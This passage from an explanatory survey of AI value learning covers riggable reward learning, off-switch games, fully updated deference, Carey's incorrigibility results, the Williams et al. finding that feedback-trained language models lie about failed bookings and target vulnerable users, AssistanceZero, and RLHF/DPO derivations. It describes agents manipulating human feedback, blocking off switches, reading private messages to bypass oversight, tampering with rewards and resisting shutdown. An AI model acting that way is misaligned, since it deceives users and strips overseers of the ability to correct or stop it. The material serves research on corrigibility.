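- 1.5R_D − 0.5R_B if both would say "doctor",
- 0.5R_B + 0.5R_D if they would disagree.

When the child hears "banker" from its mother, its family is equally likely to agree on banking or to disagree, and the average of the functions for those two cases is R_B.

This gives designers little reassurance. For the chess agent, the larger set of environments must include coins that land differently depending on whether the agent swaps the rewards. The agent still swaps them and loses on purpose. The theorem shows that an engineer can describe the agent as learning facts about its environment, but the designers never chose those facts as the basis for its values.

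A riggable rule can also lead an agent to choose an action that scores worse than an alternative under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the child who knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor" now loses 1 point for asking its mother, whichever career is right. Asking her leads to banking and a reward of 9, while asking its father leads to medicine and a reward of 1, so the child asks its mother. But asking its father would have scored 10 instead of 9 under the banker function, and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor function. The child therefore gives up a point under both functions, even though it maximises W perfectly.

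Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable rule never does this. They also prove that a rule is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make its best policy do this. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another in a way that preserves weighted averages. A riggable rule that causes no such loss with one set of reward functions could therefore cause it with another.

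### Pointless questions and avoided ones

In Armstrong and colleagues' grid experiment, the father is one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother is two squares east. A pile of money one square north is worth 10 under the banker function, and a stethoscope one square south is worth 1 under the doctor function. The agent loses 0.1 each turn. It gives each career a probability of 0.5 until it asks a parent, after which it is certain of the answer.

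The researchers counted the mother's answer as correct. They compared the standard agent with a second agent whose learning rule depended only on what the mother would say if asked. The table gives the values of the best policies.

| What the agent knows about its parents | What the standard agent does | Value by its own rule | True value | Second agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
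| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, on either career | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother will certainly say "banker", the standard agent still walks over to ask her and walks back. It can predict her answer, but its rule gives banking a probability of 1 only after she has spoken. The four extra turns reduce its reward by 0.4 under either reward function.

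When both parents will say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking them. It expects 5 from the money (half of 10) if it doesn't ask, and it can earn less than 1 if it does. The correct reward function gives it nothing for the money and deducts 0.1 for the turn. A designer who monitored only the agent's own estimate would see 4.9 and prefer this agent to the one that earns 0.9.

When all four combinations are equally likely, the standard agent asks its father because he is nearer, which saves two turns. Half the time the parents agree, and the agent averages 5.2. When they disagree, it acts on the wrong answer and gets −0.3, so its true average is 2.45. This figure depends on counting the mother as correct. If the father were the authority instead, the agent's true average would be 5.2.

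### Can a Bayesian learner bias its own learning?

Dewey's claim that a well-behaved learning rule prevents this kind of steering rests on a property of Bayesian updating. An agent can expect to learn something, but it can't expect its probabilities to rise or fall on average. If Rosa's robot gives tea a probability of 0.6 and asks her, the probability will rise to 1 if she says "tea" and fall to 0 if she doesn't. The robot gives the answer "tea" a probability of 0.6, so the average afterwards is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, the same as before.

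Suppose the coffee machine fails half the time, so that trying to make coffee for someone who wants it is worth only 0.5. Asking and obeying is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.7. The robot can also rattle the tea caddy while it asks. If it does, Rosa still says "tea" whenever she wants tea, but she also says "tea" three times in four when she wants coffee, out of politeness.

If the robot rattles the caddy, Rosa says "tea" with probability 0.9. A learning rule that takes her word at face value gives rattling a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.85, so the robot rattles. By her real preferences, rattling is worth only 0.55, because on three mornings out of ten she wants coffee but is too polite to say so.

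A robot that applies Bayes's rule and knows how rattling affects her answer will discount that answer. If she says "tea", it gives tea a probability of 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. Its average probability for tea over both answers is 0.9 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.6, the same as before it asked. This robot values rattling at 0.55 and asks quietly.

Both robots have probabilities that add up to 1 after every history, but that isn't enough for Dewey's claim to hold. The learning rule must also come from a single probability model that covers the robot's actions, Rosa's answers and her preference, and her preference must be settled by something the robot cannot change.

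Researchers disagreed about whether proposed designs meet this condition. Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argued that an agent in an assistance game could force people to confirm whichever reward function was easiest to maximise. In the comments, Paul Christiano replied that a Bayesian learner has no incentive to do this if its actions don't affect people's values, as designers usually assume.

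In an example from Jessica Taylor, a machine assigns a 40% probability to a person liking heroin. A dose is worth 5 if they do and −5 if they don't. In the machine's model, people report their tastes correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have had a dose. The expected value of a dose is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, and the machine would learn just as much without giving one, so it doesn't.

The outcome changes if the machine uses a second, more accurate model to predict the person's answer but still uses the old one to interpret it. The second model predicts that anyone given heroin will say they like it. The machine therefore expects to end up with a probability of about 0.73 that the person likes heroin, so it values a dose at about 2.3 and gives one. Taylor objected that nobody had proposed such a design, and Christiano thought it an odd thing to build. But an engineer could build one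 accidentally by attaching a fixed rule for interpreting feedback to a network that predicts people well.

Armstrong answered that a single model can go wrong too. A machine that assumes people always act rationally might conclude that they enjoy heroin whenever somebody forces it on them. It would treat this as a preference they had all along, so it could act on that preference without biasing its learning in the formal sense. No test for riggability will detect this error, because the error is in the observation model.

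*Value learners & wireheading* suggests a quick informal test, which is to imagine that the agent has a magic button that rewrites human brains and ask whether pressing it would have positive expected utility. The robot that takes Rosa's word at face value would press a button that made her say "tea".

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, show how to look for such incentives using a *causal influence diagram*. The diagram has a square for each of the agent's decisions, a diamond for each reward and a circle for everything else, with arrows showing what can affect what. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. If every chain from that thing to a reward passes through one of the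 agent's later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to get better information.

For the robot that takes Rosa at her word, arrows lead from the way it asks to her answer, then to the learned reward function, and then to the reward. The robot may therefore gain by changing her answer. The Bayesian robot's reward depends on her actual preference, and no arrows lead from the robot's actions to that preference. Her answer affects the reward only by informing the robot's choice of drink. Everitt and colleagues call the Bayesian robot's design *direct learning*.

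One example compares several designs on a grid where the agent should collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the reward function, but the agent can also change it by standing on certain squares. The best policy for an ordinary reward maximiser is to change the reward function so that it rewards both rocks and diamonds, then collect both. A direct learner that trusts the user visits the user first and then collects diamonds.

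A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. The result for direct learning also requires that the user's feedback affect the world only through the agent's actions. This requirement fails if Rosa's sister puts the kettle on whenever she hears Rosa say "tea", and the robot then has a reason to make Rosa say it.

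Even when all the assumptions hold, the robot has a reason to seek more information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might interrogate people forcefully to get it. Direct learning also depends heavily on the observation model, which describes how Rosa's answers relate to her true preference. The designers have to supply this model because the robot never sees her true preference and so can't learn the relation from data.

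### Learning what would have happened

The second agent on Armstrong's grid used a repair that works on any learning rule, including one that takes answers at face value. Suppose somebody will write a reward function in an hour and seal it in an envelope. If an agent's goal is to maximise whatever is in the envelope, it can put its own function there. It gains nothing by doing this if its goal is instead to maximise what the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, because the agent's function is no evidence of what the person would have written.

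To apply this to a learning rule, the engineer chooses a default policy π₀ and defines

$$P(R\mid\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h).$$

The right reward function in an environment is the one the original rule would have learned there if the agent had followed the default. The new rule is uninfluenceable by construction. On the grid, the default was to walk east to the mother, so the agent tried to work out what she would have said.

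The choice of default can decide what the agent learns. If Armstrong and colleagues had made the default "walk west", the father would have been the authority. In a kitchen, a sensible default is "what Rosa would have said if the robot had asked quietly", but someone has to define "asked quietly".

The agent must also predict what would have happened. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent can learn this from experience if people respond in the same stable way in the real and the imagined case. The designers then don't have to specify an observation model, although the calculation may take a lot of computing power.

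A more serious drawback is that the agent may ignore real corrections. Suppose Rosa sees the robot put salt in her tea and tells it that she hates salt. She would never have mentioned salt if the robot had followed the default, so the repaired rule may give her complaint no weight. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a learning process which people can modify as it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process have to decide a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the repair with an agent that plans as if its learning process will never change, and so has no reason to stop its designers from replacing that process.

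Armstrong's 2015 paper removes the incentive by compensating the agent instead. When its utility function changes from u to v, the agent receives a constant equal to the utility it expected under u minus the utility it now expects under v. A child who expected 10 from banking and now expects 1 from medicine receives 9, so the child has no reason to avoid the parent who says "doctor", but also no reason to seek advice. The agent would also sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now.

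### When the agent can change what people want

These repairs work best if people's preferences are fixed before the agent acts. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study agents that can change those preferences. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at 100. A system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

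An engineer could add Bob's state of mind to the description of the world, as in the hidden-fact version of value learning. This would let the system predict his ratings, but it wouldn't settle whether the original Bob or the converted Bob should judge the result. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of making that choice and conclude that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

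A system that judges everything by a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences would push him into poetry, changing what he wants as a side effect, and then keep him there because he originally wanted to be a poet.

Another option, similar to the counterfactual repair, is to use the preferences people would have had if the system had done nothing. This stops the system from gaining from Bob's conversion, but it also rules out crediting a tutor or therapist for improving someone's preferences. The system can still push Derek into poetry.

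Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which the system may act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as the result of doing nothing. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this standard. Making the system short-sighted doesn't reliably help either, because clickbait is rewarded immediately and the loss of trust comes later.

### Models trained on user feedback

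The theory describes what an ideal planner would gain by steering its learning. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that ordinary training can lead a language model to similar behaviour. They had other language models play the users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained for safety, and rate its replies. They then repeatedly trained it towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones. This procedure in effect treats a thumbs-up as proof that the reply was good, like the robot that takes Rosa at her word.

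Within a few rounds the model behaved badly in all four settings the researchers tried. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and agreed with extreme political opinions. It left out the dangers when users asked whether to try something harmful. When its booking tool failed, it told users the booking had succeeded, because they gave poor ratings if it admitted the error. The false booking report does not change the user's preferences, but it corrupts the evidence about whether the model satisfied them. The harmful advice led users to try the activity, and the researchers had set up the simulation so that those who did enjoyed it and might rate the model higher afterwards.

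In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and behaved well with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained model and the original. A test that averages over users can easily miss this kind of behaviour, because most users never see it.

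Two attempted remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though it did improve the model's scores on standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the trained model from lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

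The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that the setting with harmful advice was unrealistic. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the experiment provides little evidence about slow changes in what people want. It shows that a model can influence its own feedback without a long-term plan, because training reinforces whatever happened to win good ratings. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They expect paid raters to be harder to exploit individually, since a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge it.

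Some errors in feedback exist before a model does anything to cause them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews evidence that people prefer responses that agree with them and overrate the accuracy of assertive ones. A model can also affect who gives it feedback. If its answers attract users who already agree with it, their ratings will confirm those answers. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) concerns a loop of this kind, which resembles the child's choice of parent.

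Personalised systems have more opportunity to change preferences because they talk to the same person for months. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalisation but warns that such systems might gradually shift users' preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions. Carroll and colleagues define influence as a difference between how people's preferences develop with the system and how they would have developed if it had done nothing. A developer could estimate that difference by giving the system to a random half of a group of volunteers and asking everyone the same questions about their preferences months later.

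## How long uncertainty about values makes an agent ask and defer

Even an agent that cannot steer its learning may stop consulting people once it expects to learn nothing more from them. It seems natural that a machine which is unsure of its goal will act cautiously and keep checking. michaelcohen (2023), in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, argues that uncertainty alone doesn't have this effect. An agent that expects to learn nothing more just maximises the average of its candidates, as the office-supplies robot did. What matters is how much it expects to learn, which the post measures as

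$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_U P_{t+m}(U)\,\log_2\frac{P_{t+m}(U)}{P_t(U)}\right],$$

where P_t gives the agent's probabilities now and P_{t+m} gives them m steps later.

Rosa's robot gives tea a probability of 0.6, or about 0.97 bits of uncertainty. If it can ask her and she answers truthfully, it expects to gain all 0.97 bits of information. If she has left a note saying "surprise me" and gone out, it is just as uncertain but expects to learn nothing, so it makes tea.

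If Rosa's taste never changes, the expected gains over all future mornings can't total more than 0.97 bits, so the robot can't expect to gain 0.1 bits a morning for more than nine mornings. According to the post, which cites a theorem, the gain falls to zero fairly fast. In the comments, Rohin Shah objected that the theorem covers only the limit, not how fast the gain approaches it, but agreed that uncertainty makes a difference only while there is something left to learn.

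The agent therefore needs to understand the right goal well by the time it stops learning. Shah thought this understanding need not be perfect. A household robot doesn't need the best possible cleaning schedule as long as it cleans fairly regularly.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a robot gains by letting a person stop it. The robot's objective is the person's utility. It is considering an action worth U to her, and only she knows U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

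Suppose Rosa's robot is considering rearranging her kitchen cupboards. It thinks she is equally likely to love the result, worth 10, or hate it, worth −8. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1. If Rosa judges perfectly, she stops the robot whenever the action would be bad, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and the robot waits.

Now suppose she makes the wrong decision 20% of the time. Waiting is worth

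$$0.5\times0.8\times10-0.5\times0.2\times8=3.2,$$

so the robot still waits. If she is wrong 45% of the time, waiting is worth only 0.95 and the robot acts at once. The switch comes at an error rate of 4/9, or about 44%.

If Rosa is wrong 45% of the time, her order to stop is weak evidence. It lowers the robot's probability that she would love the new cupboards only from 0.5 to 0.45, and acting still has an expected value of 0.1. Her decision gives the robot about 0.007 bits of information, which is too little to change what it should do. Expected information gain is therefore necessary for deference but not sufficient.

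In general, the robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],0\},$$

where π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if she is rational, and is positive if the robot thinks U could be either above or below zero. Her decision has to depend on U. If a faulty fuse switched the robot off half the time at random, waiting would be worth 0.5, and the robot would do better to bypass the fuse.

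The robot's confidence matters as much as the person's reliability. The next table keeps Rosa's error rate at 20% and varies the robot's probability that she would love the new cupboards.

| Probability that she would love it | Act at once | Switch off | Wait for her decision | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −6.2 | 0 | −0.64 | Switch off |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 3.2 | Wait |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 0 | 7.04 | Act at once |

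The robot stops waiting once its probability rises above about 0.76. So a robot that has watched Rosa for long enough may start to overrule her, even though her judgement is no worse than before.

People probably err less often when more is at stake, and the paper models this too. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C).$$

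Here π′(U) is how sharply the person's willingness to go ahead rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and her decisions follow her interests. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random.

Sometimes a robot should not defer. In the paper's example, an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer its passenger an off switch.

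A designer might try to preserve deference by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. In a version of the game where the robot gets a noisy reading of the person's preference, this strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian calculation, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more sharply when it had more actions to choose from.

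### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn about U from that source, and then decide for itself.

Suppose the robot could read Rosa's private messages and learn for certain whether she would love the new cupboards, with a loss of 0.5 for the intrusion. Blocking the switch, reading the messages and acting on them is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. If Rosa judged perfectly, waiting would be worth 5 and the robot would leave the switch alone. But if she is wrong 20% of the time, waiting is worth 3.2, so the robot blocks the switch.

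Rosa also does better this way if the robot understands the messages. But if it reads every message backwards, it rearranges the cupboards exactly when she would hate it. Her true average is then −4 − 0.5 = −4.5, while the robot still expects 4.5, and she can no longer stop it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls the general difficulty the problem of *fully updated deference*. He was criticising the research programme of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which hopes that uncertainty about human preferences will make machines *corrigible*, meaning that they let people correct them or switch them off. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument with a machine that considers it equally likely that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples.

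When the machine starts making blue paperclips, its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, which rules out blue. If the machine now guesses between the other two theories, it has a 50% chance of being right. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they really want, which may also score fairly well by the machine's eventual standard. If that score is above 50%, the machine does better to allow the shutdown than to guess. With a million theories left instead of two, even a very slight overlap between human aims and the machine's would be enough to make shutdown the better choice.

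But the machine can also refuse to shut down, find out which theory is right, and then act on it. This scores nearly 100% by the machine's own standard, so shutting down is best only if people left to themselves would score about as well, or if finding out lowers the score too much. People who actually want neither paperclips nor staples most need the switch, but they would score much lower.

Russell replied that such a machine would have to start by assigning zero probability to every other human preference. A machine whose starting probabilities ruled out very little (a weak prior) would act cautiously and ask permission while it learned. He also argued that "keep observing" is itself an action, which the machine could announce before taking. It would then wait for an answer unless it was certain what the person would decide.

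Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring when further evidence is no longer worth the effort, which can happen well before it is certain. The machine can foresee that moment and start protecting itself beforehand. He worries that, under any learning rule people know how to write, the average of the remaining candidates would by then be far from what people value.

The cupboard example supports part of each position. A robot that expects Rosa to judge perfectly announces its plans, as Russell claims. When she errs and the robot has a better source of evidence, it doesn't announce them, even if its prior isn't falsely certain of anything. Whether its silence harms her depends on whether it interprets the other source correctly.

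Russell also argued that a prior which missed the true utility function but included one that differed from it by 0.1% would still give people at least 99.9% of the possible benefit. This is right if the 0.1% measures what people lose when the machine maximises the wrong function. It doesn't follow if the 0.1% means that the function omits one consideration in a thousand, because a maximiser may sacrifice that consideration entirely.

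Shah did not find the objection from fully updated deference very compelling. In the comments on michaelcohen's post, he argued that the difficulty comes earlier, when designers have to build a pool of candidates that includes the truth and specify how likely each observation is under each candidate. Shah pointed out that this second choice is arbitrary and not a fact about the world, so designers cannot make sure they have it right. If they somehow solved both problems, the machine might still prevent them from switching it off, but Shah thought that would be fine: "It would be aligned but not corrigible." michaelcohen agreed about the observation model but was less convinced that the problem was prohibitively hard.

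### What happens when the model is wrong

A switch is most useful when designers have made a mistake, and this is the case that the reassuring theorems exclude. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studies robots whose reward function may contain a programming error. (CIRL is short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.)

The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one, which is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. The person knows which value the risky action has and recommends an action. In one robot in ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the robot calculates the risky action as worth 2 or 54. That robot always takes the risky action, whatever the person recommends. Across all robots, this loses 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases can't make up the loss.

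Adding an off switch to the game does not change the outcome, because the faulty robot assigns a value of 0 to shutting down and at least 2 to carrying on. It already assumes that people occasionally give a wrong order, and it treats the order to shut down as one of those mistakes.

The designers could instead wire the switch to override the robot's decision. The person can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot does anything else, which gives an average of 0.9. This works only while the robot can't avoid the switch, because the faulty robot will take any other route it has to the risky action.

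Carey tries two ways to remove that incentive. The first is a large reward for shutting down, but this leads correctly programmed robots to shut down as well, so nobody benefits. The second, similar to Armstrong's compensation for changes in utility, gives the robot the reward it would have expected from carrying on. The robot then lets itself be switched off if avoiding the switch would lose it any reward, but avoids the switch if it could gain even a little by doing so, for instance by reusing the switch's parts.

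A mistaken prior causes the same problem. Suppose the robot's designers never considered that Rosa might hate having her cupboards rearranged, so the robot's prior gives that possibility a probability of zero. Bayes's rule can't raise a probability from zero, so when she reaches for the switch, the robot concludes that she has made a mistake and carries on.

One proposed safeguard is a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while a program checks whether the robot's model predicts the person's choices. If the predictions are poor, the robot keeps obeying permanently. Carey shows that this can fail if the robot can't tell two actions apart. Suppose it treats "switch off" and "pause" as a single command and always responds by pausing. It may predict the person's orders perfectly throughout the trial and still never switch off afterwards.

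Carey concludes that designers should want a small shutdown module that they can verify separately and that the robot has no incentive to remove, even if its prior, reward function or list of actions is wrong. He thinks a value learner could meet these conditions but does not show how.

A later result makes fewer assumptions about where the error lies. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a no-go theorem for agents that simply maximise expected reward under their current beliefs. Shutting down earns these agents zero for ever, while even states that people consider catastrophic earn more than zero. The agents can also tamper with their reward, replacing all later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest normal reward. An agent in a catastrophic state therefore earns more by staying on than by shutting down, and still more by tampering. Uncertainty about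 which state it is in doesn't make it shut down, because every state it might be in earns more than shutdown.

### Learning first and learning while acting

In *reward learning*, a robot first infers a reward function from what people do or say, then maximises it. In an assistance game, the robot plans its learning and its actions together, so its early actions can take into account what it will learn later.

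Suppose Rosa is in the shower and can't answer for five minutes. The kettle takes five minutes to boil, brewing takes one more, and each minute's delay subtracts 0.02. A robot that learns first waits for her answer, then boils the water and brews the drink, which takes eleven minutes. It gets 1 − 0.1 − 0.22 = 0.68. A robot that plans both parts together boils the water while it waits, because both drinks need boiling water. It finishes in six minutes and gets 0.78. Making tea without asking would give 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48.

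The learn-first robot behaves exactly like the assistant under four conditions. It asks all its questions before it does anything else, the questions do nothing except bring answers, it learns nothing more about the person's preferences afterwards, and it chooses its questions for their value to the later plan. The first three conditions imply that the robot should maximise the average reward once it has finished asking. The kettle example breaks the first condition, because the robot can do something useful before it hears the answer.

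Shah and colleagues compared the two designs in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cite the paper as showing that an assistant can satisfy human preferences better than traditional reward learning does.

Shah's thesis, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, describes a further drawback of inferring a reward and then optimising it. A robot can learn a lot from a room that people have arranged to suit themselves. An unbroken vase on a shelf, for example, suggests that they want it unbroken. But a robot that maximises only what it infers this way will strongly prefer to leave everything as it is. Shah therefore uses the state of the room to set the robot's initial beliefs about what people want, which later interaction with them can revise.

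### A building assistant that learns from corrections

Critics of Russell's programme also argued that nobody knew how to build uncertainty about values into modern neural networks. Russell objected that systems such as the game-playing program AlphaZero still use old-fashioned search through possible moves. Laidlaw and colleagues extended AlphaZero to make AssistanceZero, a Minecraft building assistant.

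The person and the assistant work in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Each correct placement or removal earns them both one point, and each incorrect one loses them both a point. The standard algorithm that built almost nothing had to learn from a very noisy score how to guess the plan of the house and act on its guess at the same time. Early in training most of its changes were wrong, so it learned to leave the blocks alone.

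AssistanceZero separates these tasks. Its network predicts the plan and the person's next action, and estimates which actions are promising and how well the build is going. A search program uses the predictions to look ahead. The trained assistant built about 27% of each house itself, and did just as well when the researchers turned the search off after training.

A reward scheme that seems easier to learn from could undermine deference. The researchers tried rewarding the standard algorithm only for its own actions, not the person's. This helped slightly, but they warn that such an assistant might prevent the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

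Training the assistant also required a realistic simulated person. The researchers recorded five people over 18 building sessions. Programs trained only to maximise the score built much too fast: they finished at least 99% of a house in ten minutes, while people finished 80%. The best programs trained to imitate the recorded actions finished about 41%. A combination of imitation and planning reached 75%, and the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

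They compared this assistant, AssistanceZero, with one that learned to imitate people building houses and then to imitate an expert helper. The simulated person needed 245 building actions alone, 241 with the imitator and 179 with AssistanceZero. In a study with real people, each participant built the same house five times: once for practice, then alone and with each of three helpers, in random order. Participants rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and a human expert's at 4.0. AssistanceZero also reduced the number of actions they needed. They were impressed that it would break the remaining wrong blocks after they had broken one or two.

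The researchers did not compare it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for training chatbots, in which people compare possible replies. They thought people would struggle to judge single steps, such as whether moving left was better than moving up.

The experiment shows that a trained network can act usefully while unsure of the goal, and can treat correction as evidence. It doesn't test Carey's problem, because the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, which made the assistant's expectations roughly right, and because nobody asked the assistant to accept being switched off.

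### What a person can convey in one action

An assistant may fail to accept a correction because it misjudges how people communicate. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an example in which a person and a robot build a shape from blocks. They have placed two, and each will add one more, starting with the person. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

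A *literal* robot assumes that she builds as if she were alone. Someone who wants the wide shape would then put her block at the side, while someone who wants the tall one would choose either place with equal probability. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.25 for the wide shape. If she puts her block at the side, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.25\times1}{0.25\times1+0.75\times0.5}=0.4.$$

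The robot still assigns a higher probability to the tall shape and puts its block on top. If she also puts her block on top, the robot rules out the wide shape. She can't get the wide shape whatever she does, and the same is true whenever the robot's starting probability for the wide shape is below 1/3.

A *pragmatic* robot assumes that she takes its reaction into account. Someone who wants the tall shape should put her block on top, because that makes her goal clear to the robot, whereas a block at the side might not. The robot therefore infers from a block at the side that she wants the wide shape, and completes it.

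The paper proves that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies if every goal has its own distinguishing action and nobody loses anything by using it. A program can check whether a game meets these conditions about as fast as it could solve the game if the goal were known. The proof assumes that the person is fully rational and shares the robot's starting probabilities, and that the goal is on the robot's list. "Corrigible" here means that the person can steer the robot to any listed goal in one step, which is weaker than being able to switch it off.

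The results depend on the assumption about how she reasons. If she builds as if she were alone, the literal robot always completes the tall shape, which is the right one 75% of the time. The pragmatic robot is right whenever she wants the wide shape but only half the time when she wants the tall one, so it is right 62.5% of the time overall. It gives her more control, but it makes more mistakes if she doesn't know how to use that control. The paper argues for this kind of robot because it responds more to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate.

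In the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, the person's preference can differ from round to round, so the assistant always has something new to learn from her, unlike a robot that has to learn one fixed preference. They don't assume that the person and the assistant already understand each other.

With these learning algorithms, the pair's total reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The average shortfall from that 63% halves with every sixteenfold increase in the number of rounds. If the two start with a shared codebook that links sequences of human actions to assistant strategies, a fourfold increase is enough to halve it. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt. The 63% is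 a worst-case guarantee, and a pair may do much better in ordinary cases.

These guarantees require that both players follow the prescribed algorithms, that the assistant sees the reward after each round, and that the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. If Rosa stops wanting coffee on Tuesday because the robot made it badly on Monday, the guarantees no longer apply. The researchers prove that learning to assist well has fundamental limits when preferences can react to earlier rounds.

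## The equivalence in language model training

Chatbot developers usually train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and rarely build assistance games. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) learns a reward function from these choices and then trains the model to maximise it. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the model on the choices without a separate reward function. In theory the two methods have the same best policy, much as a value learner and the maximiser of W do. But when researchers train models both ways on the same data, the results often differ.

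### RLHF in two stages

A language model is a policy whose actions are *tokens* (words or pieces of words). The probability that it gives a complete answer y to a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Training starts from a *reference model*, π_ref, which developers have usually already trained on examples of good answers.

In the first stage, engineers fit a *reward model* r(x, y), which gives a number to each answer. They need an observation model to connect these numbers to people's choices, and the usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ at

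$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probability that a person chooses y₁ is 0.5 if the two rewards are equal and 0.75 if the reward for y₁ is higher by 1.1. This is the Boltzmann model of Rosa's mistakes, applied to two options. The engineers choose the reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable. In doing so, they assume that everyone who compares answers has the same reward function, which is false when people disagree.

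In the second stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The KL term penalises the language model for departing from the reference model. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and β sets its weight. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model scores too highly. The algorithm repeatedly samples answers from the language model, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

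*Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (2023) describes RLHF as complex and often unstable, and replaces both stages with a single calculation similar to training a classifier.

### The identity that joins RLHF and DPO

A course lecture by Lambert divides the derivation of DPO into four steps. The first is to find the policy that maximises the RLHF objective. For any reward function r, let

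$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

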